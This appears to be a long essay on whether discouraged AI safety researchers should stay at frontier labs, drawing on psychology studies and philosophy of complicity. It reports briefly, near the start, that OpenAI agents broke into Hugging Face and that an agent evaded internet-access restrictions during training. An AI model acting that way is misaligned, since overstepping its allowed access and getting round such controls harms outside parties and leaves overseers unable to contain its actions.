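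In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This should worry anyone who expected safety researchers inside Anthropic to hold the company to its promises.

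But some of those researchers may have supported the change. A reader of Carlsmith's post had quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic but speaking only for himself, said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, such as persuading governments to regulate or other companies to stop. An employee who agreed with him might see the old pledge as a mistake. Outsiders can't tell from the new policy whether it reflects the views of such employees or was adopted over the objections of more cautious colleagues.

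The pauses at OpenAI came after security failures. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported a two-week pause in some training after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused more work in September because an agent had evaded restrictions on its internet access during training, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The incidents explain the timing, but employees who had worried about such failures may have helped bring about the pauses. Without those employees, managers might have fixed the immediate fault and carried on.

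Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Leike had stayed, or what Anthropic would have done without the safety researchers it hired. Resignations make news even when they change nothing, whereas a researcher who talks her colleagues out of a dangerous release may leave no public trace. The public record therefore probably understates what people achieve by staying and arguing. But people who stay have reasons to exaggerate their private influence, and outsiders can't check it. Comparing those who left with those who stayed doesn't show how much staying helps either, because people often leave after their managers have stopped listening to them.

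An employee can gather somewhat better evidence about her own influence. Before each decision she cares about, she can write down what she expects her managers to do if she says nothing. After a year of raising objections, she can count how often they did something else. Her guesses will be imperfect. She should also count the major decisions separately, because managers may give in to a critic on many small matters and overrule her whenever much is at stake.

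## What studies show about working without hope

Akash thinks people can keep making an effort after they lose hope, and Elmore claims that people who stay at a frontier lab lose their judgement. Psychologists have tested versions of both ideas, but mostly on protesters, students, patients and bankers, so their results only partly apply to AI safety researchers.

### Belief in success and willingness to act

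Psychologists who study protest ask people whether they think their group can get what it wants, such as whether students can stop a government from introducing tuition fees. They call this belief group efficacy. It is close to epistemic hope, but it concerns what the group can do together rather than how much any one member adds.

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears found in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008) that people who believe in their group's power are more likely to join collective action, such as petitions and demonstrations. The average correlation across 53 samples was 0.34, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. A sense of injustice (0.35) and identification with the group (0.38) correlated with joining about as strongly.

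A larger review reached similar results and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action*, combined 403 samples with 123,707 people. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates what people intend to do from what they do:

| Motive | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour |
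|---|---|---|
| Identification with the group | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sense of injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Belief in the group's power | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The behaviour column matters more for someone wondering whether she will keep working. If belief and activity both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of people with above-average belief are also more active than average, compared with 42% of those with below-average belief.

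Moral conviction is the only one of the four motives that predicts behaviour as well as it predicts intentions, though the figure for behaviour rests on only ten results. When Agostini and van Zomeren put all four motives into one statistical model, moral conviction and identification still predicted action after controlling for injustice and belief in success. This fits Akash's Carol, who could be working because she thinks it is right or because of the people she works with. But the model explained only 27% of the differences in how much people took part, so other factors matter a great deal.

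Nearly all of these studies compare different people at one moment, so they show that sceptics do less than believers but not whether believers do less after becoming sceptics. Only seven of the 2021 results on belief in success came from studies that could show cause and effect. Their average, 0.40, was no lower than that of the rest, which suggests that belief causes some of the action. *When social movements fail or succeed* (2023) points out that the standard models explain why people join a movement but not how taking part then affects them.

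A meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo (2013) is closer to the situation of someone losing hope, because its 38 studies followed the same people over repeated tasks. People's confidence in their own ability correlated 0.23 with how well they did next, but this fell to 0.06 once the researchers controlled for the trend in each person's performance. Past performance predicted later confidence much better. Apparently people mostly lose confidence because they are doing badly, and losing it does little to make them do worse. However, these people usually found out quickly how they had done, whereas an alignment researcher may wait years.

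AI safety is also a job for many people, unlike signing a petition, and the protest studies don't measure how pay or marketable skills affect who stays. A salary can keep a researcher working after she loses hope, and marketable skills make it easy for her to leave.

### Hope about the climate

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies and found that hopeful people were slightly more engaged with climate change on average (a correlation of 0.18). Engagement here includes acting, intending to act, supporting climate policies and looking for information. Some climate campaigners worry that hope makes people complacent, and call the comforting kind "hopium".

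The correlation between hope and engagement depended heavily on what people were hopeful about. It was 0.40 for hope about being able to take action themselves and −0.40 for hope based on thinking that climate change isn't a problem.

Experiments that tried to make people more hopeful raised their engagement very little. The average effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation, so about 53% of people who received the hopeful message would be more engaged than the average person who didn't. Messages that society could deal with climate change had an effect of 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Messages about what the reader could do had an effect of 0.18, but only two experiments tested them. After Geiger and colleagues removed one outlier, the experiments that raised hope the most did not raise engagement the most.

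If this holds for AI safety, telling a discouraged researcher that humanity's odds are better than she thinks won't increase her effort much, and showing her something useful she could do might increase it more. This matches the distinction between the overall chance of success and one person's marginal contribution to it. The evidence is thin, though. People who are already active may feel hopeful about acting because they are doing it, which would produce the 0.40 even if hope had no effect on action.

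Most participants were students or members of the public who were somewhat concerned about the climate but not very engaged. Only one of the studies sampled climate activists, and measuring how people respond to a message that takes a few minutes to read can't show how ten years of disappointment affects a professional. The harm from climate change also grows with the amount of warming, so an activist who has given up on limiting warming to 1.5°C can still work to keep it below 2°C. Someone trying to prevent human extinction has fewer partial successes to aim for.

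### When people expect little and turn radical

People who lose faith in ordinary methods could do less or something more extreme. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) argue in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* that violence and other rule-breaking action often come from a feeling that the group is powerless. People who think they have nothing to lose may hope to provoke their opponents or unsettle a situation that won't otherwise change.

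Their first survey asked 332 students in the German state of Hessen about protests against tuition fees. On seven-point scales, each extra point of belief in the students' power went with 0.36 of a point more willingness to join ordinary protests. For arson, throwing stones and attacks on the police, the coefficient was negative, as the theory predicts, but only −0.02. Hardly any students were willing to do such things. Willingness to block buildings and highways was, if anything, slightly higher among students who believed more in success.

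Two more surveys, of 156 Muslims in India and 466 in Britain, also broadly supported the theory. The Indian survey asked whether people sympathised with groups that used violence, not whether they would use violence themselves.

Becker and Tausch make the same case in a review, adding that radical action appeals most to people who feel contempt for the authorities and not just anger. This may be because contemptuous people have given up on a relationship that angry people often still want to repair. In *By Any Means Necessary?*, Jimenez-Moya, Spears and colleagues found in two studies that people who identify only weakly with a disadvantaged group are more willing to endorse radical action on its behalf, perhaps because they worry less about harming its reputation. Someone who has lost hope and her attachment to the AI safety community would resemble them.

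The 2021 meta-analysis doesn't support the theory. Where the measure of action included violence, belief in the group's power still correlated with more action. The correlation was 0.31 across 21 results, slightly below the 0.37 for peaceful action. Some of those measures mixed violent and peaceful acts, which could hide a negative relationship. The usual questions also ask whether the group can succeed without specifying how, so a person who thinks that petitions are useless but sabotage would work could answer either way.

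On this evidence, a researcher who loses hope is much more likely to do less than to turn violent. In the German survey, low belief went with a clear drop in ordinary protest and barely any rise in violence. But even a tiny rise could matter in a field where a few reckless people might do great harm. Readers raised this worry about Ladish's advice to play to one's outs.

### Letting go and holding on too long

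Carsten Wrosch and colleagues (2003) studied how people deal with goals they can't reach, surveying 115 undergraduates, a mixed group of 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to drop such goals, or to take up new ones, tended to report greater well-being.

Later work suggests that the ability to find new goals matters more than the ability to let go of old ones. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found that quality of life had a correlation of only 0.08 with the ability to let go and 0.19 with the ability to find new goals. In samples at risk of depression, people who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms, which is a reason for caution for anyone whose hopelessness may be a symptom of depression.

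These are correlations with what people say about their own habits, and cheerful people may simply find it easier to change course. The goals are also personal, such as a career or recovery from an illness, and the person who gives one up bears most of the loss. If a researcher abandons useful work on AI safety, the harm falls mainly on other people, and a measure of her own well-being won't capture it. The parents of sick children are an exception, since their goal was their child's health. But they had to give up other goals to care for the child, and the study doesn't show that they would have been happier if they had stopped caring for the child.

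Research on escalating commitment is about the opposite mistake, putting more into a project because it is failing. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played a company executive allocating research money between two divisions. Some chose which division to fund first, and others were given a choice someone else had made. All of them then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the division funded first less than $10 million.

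J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) ran similar experiments, some of them close copies of Staw's, and found little sign of the effect. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature and concluded that people tend to persist more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent a lot of money or time. So the tendency is probably real but less dependable than Staw's result suggested.

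Staw's experiment also applies imperfectly to people without hope. His students may well have believed that the failing division would recover, and the typical person who keeps investing in a failing plan is an optimist who can't admit that it has failed. Someone in Carol's position has already admitted it. She may still want to continue because of the years she has spent and because she recommended the plan to others, but the experiment better fits an AI safety researcher who is sure that her method is about to work.

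Steven Levitt's study of major decisions gives more direct evidence on quitting. He invited people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, to toss a coin on a website, and they made more than 20,000 tosses. People whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one, and for important decisions they were happier six months later than people whose toss came up against it. Because the tosses were random, the two groups should have been alike at the start. But the volunteers were unusual, many never answered the follow-up questions, and those who followed the result may have wanted to report that doing so had worked.

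Together, these studies suggest that people who have put years into the work and can't decide whether to leave are more likely to quit too late than too early, judged by their own happiness. People who are new to the field, or have just had a bad few months, have put less into it, and the evidence gives little reason to think that they will also stay too long. The studies don't show which error is more common when judged by the effect on AI risk, and a researcher who stays too long for her own happiness might still leave too early for everyone else's good.

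### What AI safety workers report

The best recent evidence from the field is a small survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg discussed it with Rodriguez (2026) in June on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI, animal welfare or building the effective altruism community, and most were between 25 and 45 and had under ten years' experience.

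Of these, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological strain, and 52% said it at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. The most common complaint was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of secretly not being good enough (60%). Another 59% reported some experience of burnout. Few people seemed to have a clinical disorder.

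Hopelessness or depression was much less common, at 29%. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least half of those who reported burnout did not report hopelessness. This counts against the view that most burnout in the field comes from a lack of hope. It fits better with Salamon's model, in which willpower can run out for anyone whose efforts aren't rewarded. But "burnout" meant different things to different respondents, and some people may describe a loss of hope as exhaustion.

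The strain may also have little to do with AI. When *Nature* surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because work was affecting their mental health. Like postdocs, many young people in AI safety have short contracts and compete hard for permanent jobs, and those conditions could explain a figure like 45% without any worry about human extinction.

The survey can't show how common these problems are in AI safety. People who were struggling may have been keener to answer it, or too tired to. It also mixed several causes together, and it covered people who were still working, so it can't show how many have left or whether they had lost hope. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a workspace that many AI safety organisations share, but this is one resident's impression of one summer.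 To learn what happens to people's effort after they lose hope, someone would have to ask the same researchers about their forecasts and their work every year, even if they leave.

### Whether judgement lasts

Experiments show that people cheat more when the temptation grows slowly. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) had people solve problems over three rounds and report their own scores. For one group, the reward per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per problem in the third. In the third round, when both groups could earn the same amount, about 60% of the first group cheated, compared with about 30% of the second.

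In a well-known 2009 experiment, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman found that people were also slower to object to someone else's cheating if it got worse in small steps. That finding would be more relevant to an employee watching her company change. But Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure after investigating data in some of her other papers, so the 2009 result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. Gino disputes the investigation's findings.

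These slides into cheating lasted under an hour, and everyone involved knew what counted as cheating. People at an AI lab disagree about what is acceptable. An employee who accepts a weaker safety test this year than last may be lowering her standards, or she may have learned that the old test was useless.

A bargaining experiment comes closer to that kind of judgement. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave 94 pairs of people the same evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to agree on a settlement. When people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their role changed how they read the file, even though they had money to gain from judging it accurately. An employee who first studies her company's safety record after joining will probably read it more kindly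 than she would have as an outsider, and a campaigner looking for faults will probably read it more harshly.

The most often cited study on corrupting workplaces has not held up well. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them about their jobs and half about their leisure. The employees then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, earning $20 for each win they reported. The leisure group reported winning 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the job group reported 58.2%. Employees in other industries showed no such difference, and the researchers blamed the culture of banking.

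Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 768 bankers at five banks in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to take part in such a study might be unusually honest. They could be right, but then we can't generalize the original finding from one bank to the whole industry. Similarly, evidence that one AI company corrupts its staff would be weak evidence about the others.

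Both studies measured how answering a few questions about work affected people's honesty over the next few minutes, not how years in a bank affected them. Whether a lab's employees misreport coin tosses also has little to do with whether they can still tell that a model is dangerous.

In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb studied how students' political views changed over their years at Bennington College. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, but their teachers were mostly liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, against about 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Follow-ups decades later found that most of the women had kept their liberal views. A close community can change what people believe, and the change can last after they leave.

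Elmore could cite this in her favour, but the students' judgment didn't necessarily get worse. They may have learned something, or conformed, or both. Likewise, when an employee comes to share her lab's outlook, neither she nor her critics can tell from the change alone which of these happened. Bennington also influenced students who mostly liked the place. Someone who no longer believes in her employer has some protection from its opinions, although her pay and her friends may still influence her.

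Research on moral injury suggests that many people keep their judgement and suffer for it. Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Psychiatrists first described it in soldiers. Victoria Williamson and colleagues (2018) combined 13 studies of people, mostly in the military, whose work had exposed them to such events. Exposure accounted for 9.4% of the variation in post-traumatic stress symptoms, 5.2% in depression and 2.0% in suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

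A soldier who has shot a civilian knows what happened and who did it, but a lab employee may never learn whether her work contributed to a disaster, which may not have happened yet. She therefore probably faces something milder and less definite than the soldier does. But she can feel morally injured only if she still thinks the work is wrong. In Greenberg's survey, 56% of respondents reported guilt about their work, but the figure doesn't separate guilt about what they were helping to build from guilt about taking time off.

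## When taking part makes a person complicit

Someone who feels guilty about helping to build a dangerous technology may be complicit in what its makers do, or she may be blaming herself for something she isn't responsible for. A person is complicit in a wrong that others commit if she contributes to it and shares moral responsibility for it. Philosophers disagree about how much she has to contribute and what she has to intend to be complicit, and their answers affect whether losing hope makes her moral position worse.

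Three hypothetical people no longer expect AI safety work to succeed. Ines tests models for dangerous abilities at a frontier lab, which publishes her results when it releases a model. Paul studies deception in AI models at a non-profit whose main donor got rich from shares in a lab. Ruth runs an office and a training course for newcomers, and 10 of her 40 students each year go on to work at frontier labs.

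Ines, Paul and Ruth can be complicit only if somebody else is doing wrong, so if the labs are behaving reasonably, none of the three is complicit. Suppose the labs are doing wrong, because they are racing to build something that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

### Taking part without making a difference

People who do wrong together can often say truthfully that their own share changed nothing. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson 2011) describes three attackers who each stab a man, when any two of the wounds would have killed him. Each attacker can say that the man would have died anyway. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that this is no defence. Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

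To participate, in Kutz's sense, a person has to intend to do her part in something a group is doing. Her part is whatever she ought to do for the group to reach its goal. The members need not coordinate closely, and their goals only have to overlap. If one friend buys cheese for a picnic and another buys wine, both are authors of the picnic, though each is the sole author of one purchase. Kutz applies this to the Allied firebombing of Dresden. So many airmen took part that no one airman made a difference or controlled the outcome, yet each is accountable for the raid because he meant to do his part in it.

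Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, extends the argument with a New Zealand case. A man called Larkin overheard people at a party planning to burgle a liquor store, and went to stand watch outside without telling them. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even if the burglars didn't know he was there and he had no effect on what they did. For Kutz, it is enough that standing watch is the kind of act that could have helped.

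Kutz's main example is closer to office work. After the attacks of September 2001, American government lawyers wrote memos arguing that the laws against torture did not protect certain prisoners. Officials had already decided on harsh interrogation, and much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused. But the memos gave the officials a legal justification, and Kutz considers the lawyers complicit.

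Ines is in a similar position to those lawyers, because although her company would probably release its models without her, testing is a step towards release and she does it as her part in that process. She may want a safer model while her managers want a profitable one, but a model that passes her tests and then sells well would satisfy both. On Kutz's account she is therefore complicit in the release. Paul isn't, because he doesn't intend to do any part of the labs' work. Ruth is complicit if she runs the course to supply the labs with staff, since she is then doing part of their work, but not if she means her students to work elsewhere and ten of them join labs anyway.

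Lawson thinks knowingly taking part should be enough to make a person complicit, whatever their own goal. Ruth's aim would then matter less, because she knows where her students go. Somebody would still have to show that teaching people who later join a lab counts as taking part in what the lab does.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, denies that there can be complicity without causation. In his view, accomplices affect the world through the people they help, so a failed attempt to help a wrongdoer may be wrong but isn't complicity. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) supports this requirement on the grounds that when people hold someone to account for an event, they assume that her actions and intentions partly explain why it happened.

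Gardner and Kutz are closer than they sound, because Gardner doesn't require the help to change the outcome. Someone who lends a burglar tools contributes to the burglary if the burglar uses them, even if he could have got in without them. Gardner and Kutz would disagree about Ines if nobody ever read her results. But a company that publishes her results is using them, as the burglar uses the tools.

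### Complicity by degrees

On Kutz's principle, a junior tester and a senior manager can both be accountable for the same release, which leaves open how much blame each deserves. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a way to grade it. They count a person as complicit if she knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong, even if she doesn't share its purpose or act jointly with the wrongdoer. How much blame she deserves, before anyone considers what justifies her, depends on four factors:

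- how bad the wrong is;
- how far she is responsible for her own contribution, which depends partly on what she knew or should have known;
- how much she contributed or might have contributed;
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, distinguishes degrees of complicity. A contribution close to the harm counts for more than a remote one, so firing a rifle is worse than obtaining it. It also matters whether the person could reverse what she did, whether she helped draw up the plan or followed it, and, if she followed it, whether she adopted it eagerly or merely complied.

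The table applies these factors to the three jobs, with Kutz's view for comparison.

| | Ines (lab) | Paul (non-profit) | Ruth (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the labs' wrong | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all |
| Knowledge | Sees the company's decisions up close | Knows where the money came from | Knows where her students go |
| Contribution | Direct, and repeated at each release | Little or none | Indirect, but repeated every year |
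| Shared purpose | Complies without believing | None | Little |
| On Kutz's account | Complicit | Not complicit | Depends on her aim |

Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's grading scheme differ most on Ruth. If she wants her students to work elsewhere, she isn't complicit on Kutz's account, but she is on Lepora and Goodin's as long as she knows that some of them will strengthen the labs. After five years she has sent 50 people to the labs, and she could end up contributing more than Ines does with her tests. But the students choose their own employers, which makes Ruth's contribution less direct, and the ones who make a lab safer shouldn't count against her. When Habryka closed the Lightcone offices, he had a similar worry about whom he was helping.

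They also disagree about how responsible Ines is. Kutz holds her accountable for the whole release, however little she contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin would blame her less if her tests had hardly any influence and she took no part in the decision.

Paul bears little blame on either account, because spending a donor's money doesn't help the lab it came from. This would change if the donor used the grants to make the lab look responsible, or if the lab used his research to sell its models. Gardner also mentions the possible wrong of profiting from a past wrong, as a company might by using roads that slaves built. Paul's salary could be an example, though this would be benefiting from what the labs did rather than helping them do it.

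Pauer-Studer argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that a person can also be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles of the organisation she works for. This account fits Ines best. Her company decides what a safety tester is for and what happens to the results, so she can't avoid complicity just by having private reservations.

### George and the weapons laboratory

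Someone in any of these jobs might reply that if she left, someone else would do the work. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this problem in a 1973 essay that the University of Notre Dame teaches under the title *Against Utilitarianism*. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go ahead anyway, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with more zeal.

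A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good and harm results, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's two objections. The first is that utilitarians hold a person responsible for too much, including what others will do if he refuses. The second is that a person who reasons this way can't keep his integrity, because he has to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so.

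William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has given the most detailed reply based on replaceability. His paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) describes a charity worker called Sophie who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. If George would advance the weapons programme by seven units a year and the keen candidate would advance it by ten, then by refusing the job George avoids taking part, but the programme advances by three more units a year than if he had accepted.

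MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George. His own argument is mainly about people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away, so it needs some adapting to fit Ines. He thinks the harm done in such a job is no reason to refuse it if everyone affected would be at least as well off as they would be with the likely replacement doing it. An engineer at an oil company can meet this condition, because carbon emissions harm everyone a little and she need not emit more than the next engineer would. A wheat speculator has more trouble meeting it, because she changes which poor people suffer, even if she reduces the total. Ines is more like the oil engineer, because a catastrophe from AI would kill the same people whoever tests the models. If she makes one less likely, she helps everyone she puts at risk.

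MacAskill also questions whether integrity always requires refusal. Friedrich Engels kept a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as killing for hire, where the reasons against are much stronger. His argument applies to Ines only if working for a frontier lab is more like working for an oil company than like killing for hire, and people who want her to resign may deny this.

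George's case also differs from Ines's because he would do good by being slow at a harmful job, whereas her job exists to protect people. If she has stopped trying, the keen candidate who would replace her would probably do it better. The argument for a reluctant weapons chemist to stay could then become a reason for a discouraged safety researcher to leave.

### Why replacement is usually partial

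MacAskill's Sophie makes some difference because her replacement isn't quite as good. A company may also fail to fill a post, or take a year to fill it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns readers against assuming that a job has little impact because someone else would do it. If a person suits the job well, she probably isn't easy to replace, and it would take a much more detailed analysis to be confident that she is. A candidate can start by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

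The replacement may also leave a job that someone else then has to fill, which Todd (2012) calls the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. Suppose Ines does ten units of useful safety work a year and her replacement would do eight. Her leaving means two fewer units from that job. If the replacement was doing six units at a government institute, and the institute hires a newcomer who does five, the field loses another unit, for a total of three. Ines can offset this loss, or more than offset it, in her next job.

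Her support for the company is partly replaceable too, so resigning removes only the difference between her support and her successor's. She is therefore inconsistent if she treats the good she does as irreplaceable and the harm as something that would happen anyway. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre criticising MacAskill suggests that people might do this because they can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, but are less troubled by harm when they share responsibility for it with many others.

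Even when someone else would fully replace them, Gardner thinks few people can use this as a defence. An arms dealer may be right that somebody else would have sold the weapons, but this justifies his own sales only if he made them to prevent the other dealer's, and arms dealers generally sell arms for money. In the same way, Ines can appeal to a reckless successor only if keeping that person out is among her reasons for staying. If she stays only for the salary, she can't take credit for keeping the successor out, even though her staying has that effect.

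### Arendt on the lesser evil

Schindler's reasons would pass Gardner's test, but many others who worked under the Nazis later gave similar reasons. Hannah Arendt's 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* describes officials who said they had stayed at their posts to prevent something worse, and who accused those who withdrew of thinking only of saving their own souls. Arendt didn't believe most of these officials. Few of them had conspired against Hitler, and he couldn't have governed without their expertise.

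Hannah Arendt had two objections to the argument from the lesser evil. The first was that people who choose a lesser evil soon forget that they have chosen an evil. The second was that a regime can use the argument to prepare people to accept worse evils. The Nazis introduced their measures against the Jews gradually, and at each stage officials told themselves that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

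Arendt accepted that each person in a bureaucracy is a replaceable cog. She thought this helped explain the system but didn't excuse anyone in it, because a court can still ask why someone became a cog or remained one. She also wanted people to stop saying that officials had obeyed, because she thought that only children obey and that an adult who follows orders is supporting whoever gives them.

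She said most of this applied to totalitarian rule, and a frontier lab is very different. Its employees can resign without risking their lives, and they can go to journalists or regulators. That makes staying harder to excuse, but also makes it more plausible that someone inside could prevent something worse. Her argument doesn't rule out ever choosing a lesser evil, since Schindler chose one and never forgot that it was evil. But Ines shouldn't choose by looking only at the next concession, because five small ones may each look better than resigning and together produce a job she would never have accepted at the start.

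Critics called people who withdrew from public life under Hitler irresponsible. Arendt answered that responsibility for the world requires at least some power, and that powerlessness is a valid excuse for people who have none. But she was excusing people who had withdrawn, not those who had kept working. If Ines really can't influence her company, then by Arendt's argument she has no duty to stay and reform it, but her powerlessness doesn't excuse her for continuing to help.

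### What hope changes

Kutz, Gardner and Arendt were writing about crimes, wars and dictatorships, so working out what their views imply about hope takes some extrapolation. Ines has a colleague, Ben, who does the same job for the same pay. Both think the company is acting wrongly. Ben thinks his tests have a one in five chance this year of persuading the managers to delay a dangerous model, and Ines thinks hers have almost none.

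On Lepora and Goodin's account, hope makes little difference to how complicit someone is. Ines and Ben make the same contribution and know the same facts about the company. Ben has a better justification, because he expects to prevent some of the harm, but Lepora and Goodin consider justification only after working out how complicit he is. On Pauer-Studer's account, hope makes no difference, because Ines and Ben have the same role.

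Gardner thinks that at least some questions about justification have to be settled before deciding whether someone is an accomplice, so people should hear her reasons first. If Ben helps with a release to prevent a worse one, and that reason is good enough, he may not be an accomplice. Ines can no longer give that reason because she has lost hope, so she might become an accomplice without doing anything differently.

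Kutz gives intention the most weight because he thinks the accomplice's state of mind is common to all cases of complicity. Suppose Ines once ran her tests to give her managers grounds to delay the release. She was then partly obstructing it, as Schindler obstructed production in his own factories. Now she thinks nothing she finds will delay it. Many philosophers hold that a person can't intend what she believes is impossible, so delay can no longer be her aim. If she runs the same tests because they are next on the schedule, she is only doing her part in the release.

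Losing hope can also have the opposite effect. Many people join a lab because they believe in its plan, and so they share its purpose. An employee who stops believing in the plan may go from adopting it eagerly to merely complying with it, which makes her less blameworthy on Lepora and Goodin's scale. Giving up therefore makes someone more of a participant if she had hoped to stop her company, but less of one if she had hoped it would succeed.

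### Whether the hopeless worker is more culpable

Ines may seem more to blame than Ben, because she helps a company she thinks is doing wrong and expects no good to come of it, while Ben expects to do some good. This argument is the moral counterpart of the earlier calculation, in which a researcher's support for her employer came to outweigh the benefit of her work.

But Ben's hope reduces his guilt only if it is reasonable. It would be strange if people could make themselves less guilty by taking care not to notice that their work was failing. If Ben's managers have overruled him every year for five years, and he still gives himself a one in five chance because the job pays well, he should have known better. Lepora and Goodin count what a person should have known as well as what she did know, so Ben may be as culpable as Ines, and he is less likely to leave.

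Ines is in a worse position than Ben if she has lost hope in her own contribution, but not if she has only lost hope in humanity's survival.

Kutz would not accept Ines's belief that a catastrophe is inevitable as an excuse, because he thinks people can be complicit in a harm even if they make no difference to it. An American case from 1894 suggests another reason to reject the excuse. Judge Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law wanted to kill. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the man, but the court held that depriving him of "a single chance of life" was enough to make Tally complicit. Few pessimists put humanity's chances of survival at zero. If Ines thinks they are 2%, and that her company is reducing them, she has no excuse for helping it.

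As George's case shows, some people stay because they have little choice. If Ines supports a sick parent and can't find other work, she is less to blame for staying, and the same circumstances would reduce Ben's blame equally. So Ines is more culpable than Ben only if his hope is reasonable, she has lost hope in her own work in particular, and she could leave and has no other good reason to stay. Even then she may be only slightly more to blame, since her contribution is the same as his.

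The claim hardly applies to Paul. If he loses hope and keeps taking his salary, he may be wasting a donor's money, and he should probably tell the donor so, but he isn't helping the labs any more than before. If Ruth tells her students that the field needs them when she has privately concluded that nothing they do will help, she is misleading 40 people a year about how to spend their careers, which is her own wrong rather than complicity in someone else's.

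## Career advice for people who have lost hope

Career advisers are in much the same position as Ruth. They tell strangers how to spend years of their lives, and many of them want those strangers to work on AI safety. This makes it awkward for them to advise someone who no longer thinks the work will succeed.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) gives the fullest guidance on working at frontier labs. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, governance and security are among the best ways to reduce the risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. People in those jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they work beside the people whose decisions they want to improve. They also gain skills and contacts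 for later jobs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that capable colleagues speed up a researcher's work and can make her happier.

But most jobs at these companies, including sales, communications and HR, mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous AI sooner. 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping. It also warns about the strain of repeatedly asking whether one's job does harm. In an earlier version of this advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many" lab roles had a high potential for reducing risk, but it now says this of "some".

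80,000 Hours doesn't think people should take a lab job mainly to change the company's culture. It adds that criticism is usually far more powerful from someone who does her job very well. If an employee has lost hope and is coasting, her criticism therefore probably carries less weight.

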